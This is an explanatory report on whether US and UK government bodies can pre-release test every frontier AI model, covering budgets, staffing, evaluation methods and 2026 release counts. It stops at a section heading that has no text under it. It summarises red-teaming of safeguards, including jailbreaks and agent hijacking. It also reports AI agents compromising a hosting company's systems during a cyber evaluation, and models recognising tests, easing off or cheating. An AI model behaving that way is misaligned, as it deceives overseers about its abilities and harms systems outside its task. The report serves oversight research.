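# Can one government test every frontier AI model before release, and what would a backlog mean?

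## What is government testing before release, and who does it now?

Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, means examining an AI model before its developer makes it generally available. Developers do much of this work themselves. The US and UK governments now do it too, each through a specialist body. The US body is a centre in the Commerce Department, called CAISSI since autumn 2026, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

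The agreements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer for a user, so testers cannot test for only one intended use. The frontier also moves, and there is no fixed list of frontier models. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that the institute spent its first year on systems it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones. The institute suggested using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, but acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

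### Why test before release

The main reason to test a model before release is that the developer can still fix problems before people use it, by training the model to refuse more requests, adding filters or limiting who gets access. The developer can make the same changes after launch, but people will already be using the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* applied this reasoning to a model that British testers did not receive in September 2026, arguing that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch. Some releases are also irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards.

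Governments look first for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The harm in these areas could be very large, and government testers can draw on expertise, some of it secret, that a company may not have.

A model can also do damage before release, while it is still inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents, during a cyber evaluation, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Risk can also grow after launch, when the developer connects a model to new tools or outsiders find better ways to use it. Both government bodies therefore test released models too, which leaves fewer staff for pre-release testing.

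### One test from start to finish

Testers may get access to a model only shortly before its launch, so UK AISI adopted the practice of designing, reviewing and approving its experiments, and drafting its report, before the model arrives.

The developer then gives testers access to a model, often not the same version that customers will use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, testers learn that the safeguard held, but not what an attacker would obtain by getting round it. For this reason, UK AISI asked for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for release.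 It also wanted the means to switch other safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of tasks), and the developer's own test results for comparison.

Developers and government testers both need confidentiality. UK AISI gave companies and individual test exercises code names, and restricted information to named staff. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them.

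Next come the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI described four main methods in 2024:

- Automated question sets, in which a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that human experts wrote.
- Agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. In a typical cyber task it must break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text.
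- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and probe its abilities and safeguards as a determined user might.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

Automated tests check many things quickly, and UK AISI planned to run them first, then use slower methods if a result was worrying or surprising. The tests need continuing development, and CAISSI shares some of that work with industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a product of this shared work, DualChem, a set of tests from the company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

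A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. UK AISI conceded in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might. Testers who stop early will tend to report a model as less capable than it is, which is one reason the depth of a test matters as much as its completion.

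The testers then report their findings to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this stage in unusual detail. The American testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British testers began working on safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with access to unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models. They attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. This process gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

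This account comes from OpenAI, although both governments publicly endorsed it. It also describes more extensive testing than a model ordinarily gets before release. The American team did its main attack work on ChatGPT Agent after release, and the British collaboration continued through two product launches without being tied to either. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration like this can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch.

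The developer makes the final decision about release. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI determined under its own Preparedness Framework that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged the safeguards sufficient, and did not need any government body to agree.

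### CAISSI and UK AISI

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Within weeks, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

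The centre has a new name, but its core work is much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a remit that includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The remit also covers foreign models, so not all of the centre's testing is of American models awaiting release.

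On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The five developers do not include Meta, which also trains large general-purpose models, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as every major American frontier laboratory. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how thorough each evaluation was or how many took place before release, so the total is not a count of full pre-release tests.

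The centre's work has recently become harder to judge from outside. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

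UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Besides testing models, it studies safeguards, funds outside research and maintains Inspect, a free software framework that other governments and companies also use to run evaluations.

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. The American agreements of 2024 were memoranda of understanding and were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). As of May 2026, the American centre had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had passed none of the bills that would have given it that standing. The British government announced plans in 2024 to put its institute on a statutory footing. Two years later, the institute still had no legal power to demand access to models (Cavanaugh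 and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and giving it that power would require legislation.

The weakness of that position became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving UK AISI access. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month, according to reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has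 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

Neither body can block a release, though other parts of government may be able to. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported. Executive Order 14409 deals separately with models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. These White House actions did not give the testing centre a general power to veto releases.

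### Measuring, certifying and licensing

In public debates about government testing, people often confuse measuring, certifying and licensing. Measuring produces a finding, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed or how many hours testers took to break its safeguards. Certifying provides a formal assurance that a model is safe enough by some standard, which requires an existing standard and tests reliable enough to support the assurance. Licensing grants legal permission to release a model, which requires a law that forbids release without permission.

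CAISI and UK AISI measure models rather than certify them as safe. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Later that year, in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it added that its tests were not "government safety certificates", that it never endorsed a model's safety, and that responsibility stayed with the companies.

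Evaluation methods have developed a good deal since then, so the remark about nascent science describes the field as it was at the time. The institute's role seems much the same. UK AISI now describes its work as testing leading systems before and after launch, informing policymakers and researching solutions, and it doesn't mention certificates or licences. CAISSI's remit doesn't include certifying or licensing either. The Associated Press drew a contrast with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISSI can run comparable tests on AI models, but its work on standards is limited to voluntary ones.

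Whether Britain should go further is disputed. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. The two positions are compatible if the regulator is a separate organisation. People disagree about how much less open companies would be with a tester that had power over a launch. In 2025 OpenAI showed the British testers unreleased safeguards and the internal reasoning of its monitoring models without any legal duty to do so, and it might have been more guarded with a licensing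 authority. But the events of September 2026 suggest that voluntary access can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the tester's behaviour.

When a public body only measures models, a developer can release one before its test is finished. A delay in testing would also delay the release if the law required a licence that depended on the test.

### What keeping pace means

A public body keeps pace if it finishes a sufficiently deep test of every qualifying model within that model's testing window. Qualifying models are the frontier models the body includes in its testing programme. The testing window runs from the tester's first access to the planned release, and under voluntary agreements the developer largely controls both dates. UK AISI also wants time within the window to check the results and report them to the developer.

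Adequate testing depth has no official definition, but the approach UK AISI was piloting in 2024 offers a workable one. The institute used automated tests to spot possible concerns and warned against drawing strong claims from them alone. A relevant rise in capability calls for manual elicitation and some expert red teaming, and a large jump calls for the full range of methods. How much testing a model needs therefore depends partly on the first results, which makes the workload hard to schedule in advance.

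By this definition, a testing body has fallen behind if it runs quick checks on every model but never follows up the alarming results, or if it tests thoroughly but finishes a month after launch. Its backlog is the models waiting for a test to start or finish. A model that the testers never receive is a different problem. UK AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not share it, and a larger staff would not have changed that.

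## How many models need testing, and how much work is one test?

A testing body's workload depends on how many models qualify for a test and how much work each test takes. Developers publish the dates of most of their launches, so a rough count is possible.

### Frontier releases in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released at least 18 frontier models between January and November 2026. The count includes every model that was, at launch, the strongest its developer had built or offered to the general public, as well as models that developers described as close to that level. For example, it includes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Release notes* described in July as close to Claude Fable 5 at half the price. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 count as one release because they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards and access, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large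 language models*. Each later pair of Fable and Mythos models also counts as one release.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (from October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | | 0 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | | 2 |
| March | – | GPT-5.4 | | 1 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview; Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | | 3 |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | | 1 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | – | | 1 |
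| July | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 2 |
| August | – | – | | 0 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1; Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | | 3 |
| October | – | – | Gemini 4 Argon | 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon; Gemini 4 Neon | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

Most of the release dates come from the developers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover its launches up to the summer, except GPT-5.5, which AI News Today dates to 23 April. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the company's later entries, including GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists that month's Gemini models.

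The total is a minimum because it leaves out xAI, Microsoft, Meta and any Google flagship from before October, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the choices are also debatable. A stricter count might drop Gemini 4 Neon, which Google positions below Carbon, and a looser one might add Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Eighteen releases in eleven months average one every 18 or 19 days, but they were unevenly spaced. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 5 February. Three frontier models came out between 7 and 23 April, and none in August. The three developers then launched four between 1 September and 1 October. Sonnet 5.5 and two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also came out in that period. The OpenAI pair made headlines at about the same time as Levytam's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (2026).

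Because testing happens before release, testers' busy weeks come earlier than the busy release weeks in the table. Much of the work on the early September models would have fallen in August, when no frontier model was released.

A model can also have more than one release date. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October and to the public on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra also went first to customers in a restricted programme. A staged release gives testers extra days before the public gets the model, although some outsiders are already using it.

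### Smaller, updated and specialised models

The count more than doubles if a government decides to test everything that these developers release.

| Models included | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases | 18 | 18 |
| Smaller tiers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; eight smaller GPT models; Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 4 Hydrogen | 14 | 32 |
| Updates to OpenAI chat models already in service | 5 | 37 |
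| Specialised versions: GPT-5.5 Rosalind, GPT-6 Rosalind, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4 Neon for cyber | 5 | 42 |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 44 |

Some of these additions deserve more attention than others. OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 in its chat product made answers more concise and less flattering, which gives a national security tester little reason to repeat its tests. There are few specialised versions, but some are built for fields that worry governments. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Cyber as a November release. On 30 October, OpenAI began offering approved customers GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which is for life sciences work and has its own biological safeguards.

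Smaller models are harder to exclude from testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as comparable to those of Opus 5, which had launched as a near-frontier model two months earlier. Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in its tier to launch with cyber safeguards like those on Anthropic's most capable models. A body that tested only each company's top model would have missed Sonnet 5.5.

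Google's release pace suggests the testing load will not ease soon. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* described Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* had already called the industry's move to monthly releases a permanent shift.

### Models that governments see only after release

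Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which account for 42 models, have agreed to give the US government early access. Chinese developers have no such agreement, so CAISI can test their models only after release. The same staff do both this testing and pre-release testing.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows what such a test involves. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the model's weights on 16 June 2026. The American centre, then still called CAISI, completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The team needed no permission to download the weights from Hugging Face and run the model on cloud servers it rented. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

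The assessment measured the model's abilities on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and tested its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In the safeguard tests, it refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-development tasks, in which a model works through many steps to turn a software flaw into an attack.

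By then CAISI could warn potential users and tell the rest of the government how far Chinese models had advanced, but it was too late to get the safeguards fixed before launch. CAISI measured how easily people could misuse the model through prompts alone. A deeper test would have examined a version with its refusals removed. The 22 days is an upper limit on how long this mostly automated assessment took, with no launch date to meet, since the team may not have started on the first day.

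CAISI did at least one similar job earlier in the year. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* mentions that CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, with other large language models.

### The parts of a test

Testers can reuse an evaluation once they have built it. They have to do most of the other work again for every model.

To build an evaluation, UK AISI has to write questions, check its AI graders against scores from human experts, and collect baselines, which are the results of people or earlier models on the same tasks. A score of 40% means little without them. Cyber tests are moving from single puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the older puzzles lacked realism and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so the institute builds ranges with varied operating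 systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

To get access to models, a government negotiates an agreement with each developer once and may renew it occasionally. But each new model needs its own accounts, working connections to the testers' software and settings for its safeguards. Private evaluators also ask for access. METR and Frontier Design also tested Opus 5.5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

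Testers have to repeat elicitation for each model because different models respond to different prompts and tools. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. A team in a hurry might have skipped that step and reported the lower scores. UK AISI also has to write two sets of tasks, one for elicitation and one for scoring, because practising on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

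Running the tests takes a lot of computing but relatively little staff time. One area of risk may need several sets of tasks. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator testing one model in cybersecurity alone, using a set of real software and hardware targets, a set of complete attack scenarios, and 22 smaller challenges.

After a test, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, because the score doesn't show why the model succeeded or failed. A model can fail because a server crashed or because it refused the task, and it can succeed by cheating. Software can flag suspicious passages, but people still have to decide what they mean.

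Testing safeguards is separate from testing a model's abilities, and new safeguards need their own test even on an old model. CAISI's cyber test used 30 malicious requests and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. A test like this can run automatically. Finding new attacks requires skilled people and takes longer, and it probably takes longer still as safeguards improve. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

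The last stages are checking the results, reporting them and retesting after the developer makes changes. Each fix can lead to another round of testing, which includes old attacks. OpenAI ran regression tests on Astra, repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked. Changes after launch can also require retesting. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, and a tester would want to know whether they also let more harmful requests through.

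For calendar time, the best published figures are still those from UK AISI's 2024 plan, which had three levels of testing:

- Light, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests, which add manual work, would take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, the deepest level, would take several weeks.

The institute called this plan its ideal and a work in progress, and its tools have changed since then. The plan gives elapsed weeks but not the number of staff, so nobody can convert it into hours of work. It shows that even in the quickest evaluation, running the tests may take less than half the total time, because checking and reporting also take time.

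By these figures, light tests of all 18 frontier models would take roughly 18 to 36 weeks in total, which would fit into eleven months if the models arrived evenly. If every model instead needed all three levels, one after another, and "several weeks" meant three, each would take five to seven weeks, and the team would be testing two or three models at any moment. A seven-week test would have lasted about as long as Gemini 4 Argon was current, since Google replaced it with Neon after about seven weeks.

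### A $168 test that took five months to build

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. It is better protected than the institute's earlier ranges and has no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help, and their safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off.

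GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The simulation had automated protection on its computers but no security staff responding to the attack, so the results do not show that these models could defeat a well-defended company.

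Running the test was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run took a median of 15.4 hours, used a median of 73.1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and cost a median of $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. At the median cost, all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs would have cost about $2,000 in total.

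But the $168 is only the price of using the model. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The institute has not put a price on that labour, but it must have cost far more than the runs. One engineer earning $100,000 a year would cost about $42,000 over five months, the price of 250 median runs, and Zero Energy took more than one person. The $168 also leaves out the failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute needed for comparison, and the time staff spent analysing the results.

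A testing body can spread the cost of building a range over many models if the range stays useful long enough. For a $500,000 range, each test's share of the cost would be $25,000 if the range stayed useful for 20 models, but $250,000 if it stayed useful for only two. UK AISI had hoped that Zero Energy would stay useful for a long time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

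UK AISI can still use the range to check whether other companies' models reach the same level, and it plans to do so. But it can no longer use the range to measure how much better the next OpenAI model is, except by how quickly and cheaply that model finishes. If the institute spent another five months building a replacement, about eight frontier models would appear in that time at 2026's average rate.

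The institute also has to fix a setup error that gave the models more access to the internal network than intended, although they still had no login details. The next version of the test will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Building a test is therefore recurring work, though it doesn't have to be repeated for every model.

The publication date was two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's. It doesn't show when the institute finished its tests or told OpenAI the results, so it doesn't show whether the institute did the work within the testing window.

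### Less time and harder models

In July 2026, several evaluators described growing pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on how much they could use it. Larger tests were also getting more expensive to run, and some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, were becoming too expensive.

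The people Axios named work, or used to work, for private organisations, and government testers may get better terms. But the capped connections would slow anyone running tests like Zero Energy. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run used almost 80,000 tokens a minute. Twelve runs at once would need close to a million tokens a minute and could finish in less than a day. If the cap allowed only one run at a time, the same twelve would take nearly eight days, which is longer than some evaluators had for their whole test, and adding staff would not shorten it.

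Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. That explains the short windows and limited access better than the expensive benchmarks. A law could require a company to give testers more time and a faster connection, but harder tests would still be expensive to build and run.

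Testers need harder tests because models saturate the old ones, scoring so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and the four models it was compared with all scored between 97% and 100% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems. The best score was only 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Eight weeks later, OpenAI announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench in *GPT-6 Astra*. CAISI had used its own version of the test, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the next model can't improve on a perfect score.

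A saturated test can still show that a model is at least as capable as the earlier ones that passed it. To measure how much more capable it is, testers need a new test, and they have to run older models on it too for comparison. UK AISI has been through this cycle repeatedly. Claude Mythos Preview was tested on a small, weakly defended network in April, and the institute has since built a series of harder cyber ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

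The material needed to build a test can be expensive too. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing began. A model cannot have seen the answers in training while the flaws remain unpublished, but that advantage is lost once they become public.

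Testers also have to check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. A model that has may behave more carefully than it would with real users, or try less hard at a task, and either would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that this awareness limits what it can learn from its alignment tests, which check how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. OpenAI also found that misbehaviour is harder to detect in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol by watching what the model does and how it reasons. Reading transcripts is one of the main ways to notice that a model has recognised a test, so the two problems make each other worse.

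Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic, removing details that give the test away and comparing the model's behaviour across several versions. Each of these steps requires more runs and produces more transcripts. Anthropic, for example, extended its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and said that the testing still had limits. A tester who finds no sign that the model recognised the test still cannot be sure that it didn't, and has to judge how much more checking is worthwhile before the launch.

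## What testing capacity do governments have?

American companies build most frontier models, but Britain has a larger public body for testing them than the United States does. The public record covers each body's budget, headcount and past output, but not the staff hours available for pre-release tests, so any estimate of capacity is rough.

### The United States

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. That was the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year and bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million. In November 2026, after the loan period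 had ended, ABC News reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

The money pays for a few dozen people at most. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI, which has a little over 100 technical staff, had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six small teams, which work on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The frontier assessment team works with developers on pre-release tests, but it also assesses foreign models, writes briefings for officials and builds software for large tests. The centre has 17 assignments under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and pre-release testing is only part of that work. At the end of September, none of the six teams was hiring.

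Other agencies add some capacity that does not appear in the centre's budget. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Its members include specialists from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, and evaluators from across government may join the centre's tests. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so classified work probably depends heavily on these partners. How much time they contribute is not public.

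### The count of 40 evaluations

The American centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers in August 2024. The total is weak evidence of whether the centre could keep up with frontier releases, although the monthly average seems close to their pace in 2026.

One problem is that the depth of the assessments is unclear. The GLM-5.2 assessment took up to 22 days. Forty assessments of that length, done one after another, would take 880 days, or about 29 months, but the centre had only about 20 months. It must therefore have run several at once or done many shorter ones, and the total amount of work would be very different in each case.

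The count also mixes different kinds of work. NIST gave the figure directly after describing pre-release evaluations, assessments of models already in use, and other research. It did not say how many models the 40 evaluations covered, and the centre could have evaluated one model several times. It also did not say how many results reached developers before launch, or how many models the centre turned away or never received. Without the number of requests, nobody can calculate what share of demand the centre met.

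### Changes of leadership and a halt to publication

CAISI has had two directors and an acting head in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his main job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still acting head in November, when ABC News reported that other staff had left too.

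More senior people may be leaving the centre's offices. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre more influence, and some people told the Associated Press that it might bring more money. But if the three officials stop supervising tests, that would be a large loss for an office of this size.

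The administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer, but the centre still published one, of GLM-5.2, on 17 July. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The centre's home page, already under its new name, still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news item, according to NIST. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that was already public, so its assessment is not evidence that reports on American models will resume.

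Testing seems to have continued. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before. But outsiders could no longer check how much testing it was doing or how well.

### Britain

UK AISI's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025–26. DSIT (2025), the department that runs the institute, planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as funding to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27.

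HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Budget included it. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget to £100 million. The money came too late to contribute to anything the institute achieved in 2026.

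DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. That is an average of about one model a month since the institute opened in November 2023, compared with about 1.6 frontier releases a month from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026. The average probably understates the institute's current capacity, because it includes the early months when the institute had few staff and ran hardly any tests. Even so, it is no reason to assume that 100 specialists can test every new model in depth, especially as the institute also does research.

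The British total of 30 models and the American total of 40 evaluations cannot be compared directly, because one model can go through several evaluations. Some evidence about results comes from Transformer, which noted that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. However, companies choose what to include in these documents, some American findings may be classified, and OpenAI did credit the American testers for their work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Still, one would expect a gap in published findings between two bodies with such different resources.

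### Six times or eight times the funding?

Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding, while the Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one. Both can be right, because at about $1.34 to the pound, the ratio depends on which British year one uses and whether one includes the American loan. That exchange rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

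| American funding | Against £66 million (2025–26), about $89 million | Against £60 million (2026–27), about $81 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, without the loan | 8.9 times | 8.1 times |
| $15 million, with the loan | 5.9 times | 5.4 times |

"Almost six" matches a comparison of last year's British budget with the American total including the loan, while "one-eighth" matches a comparison of this year's British budget with the American appropriation alone. The second comparison is the better guide to late 2026 because the loan period is over. If the new British money comes to £40 million a year and the American budget stays at $10 million, the British budget will rise to about 13 times the American one.

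The gap in testing capacity is smaller than the gap in funding. UK AISI spends some of its money on outside research, and its staff advantage is a little over three to one, according to Transformer.

### What a larger American centre would cost

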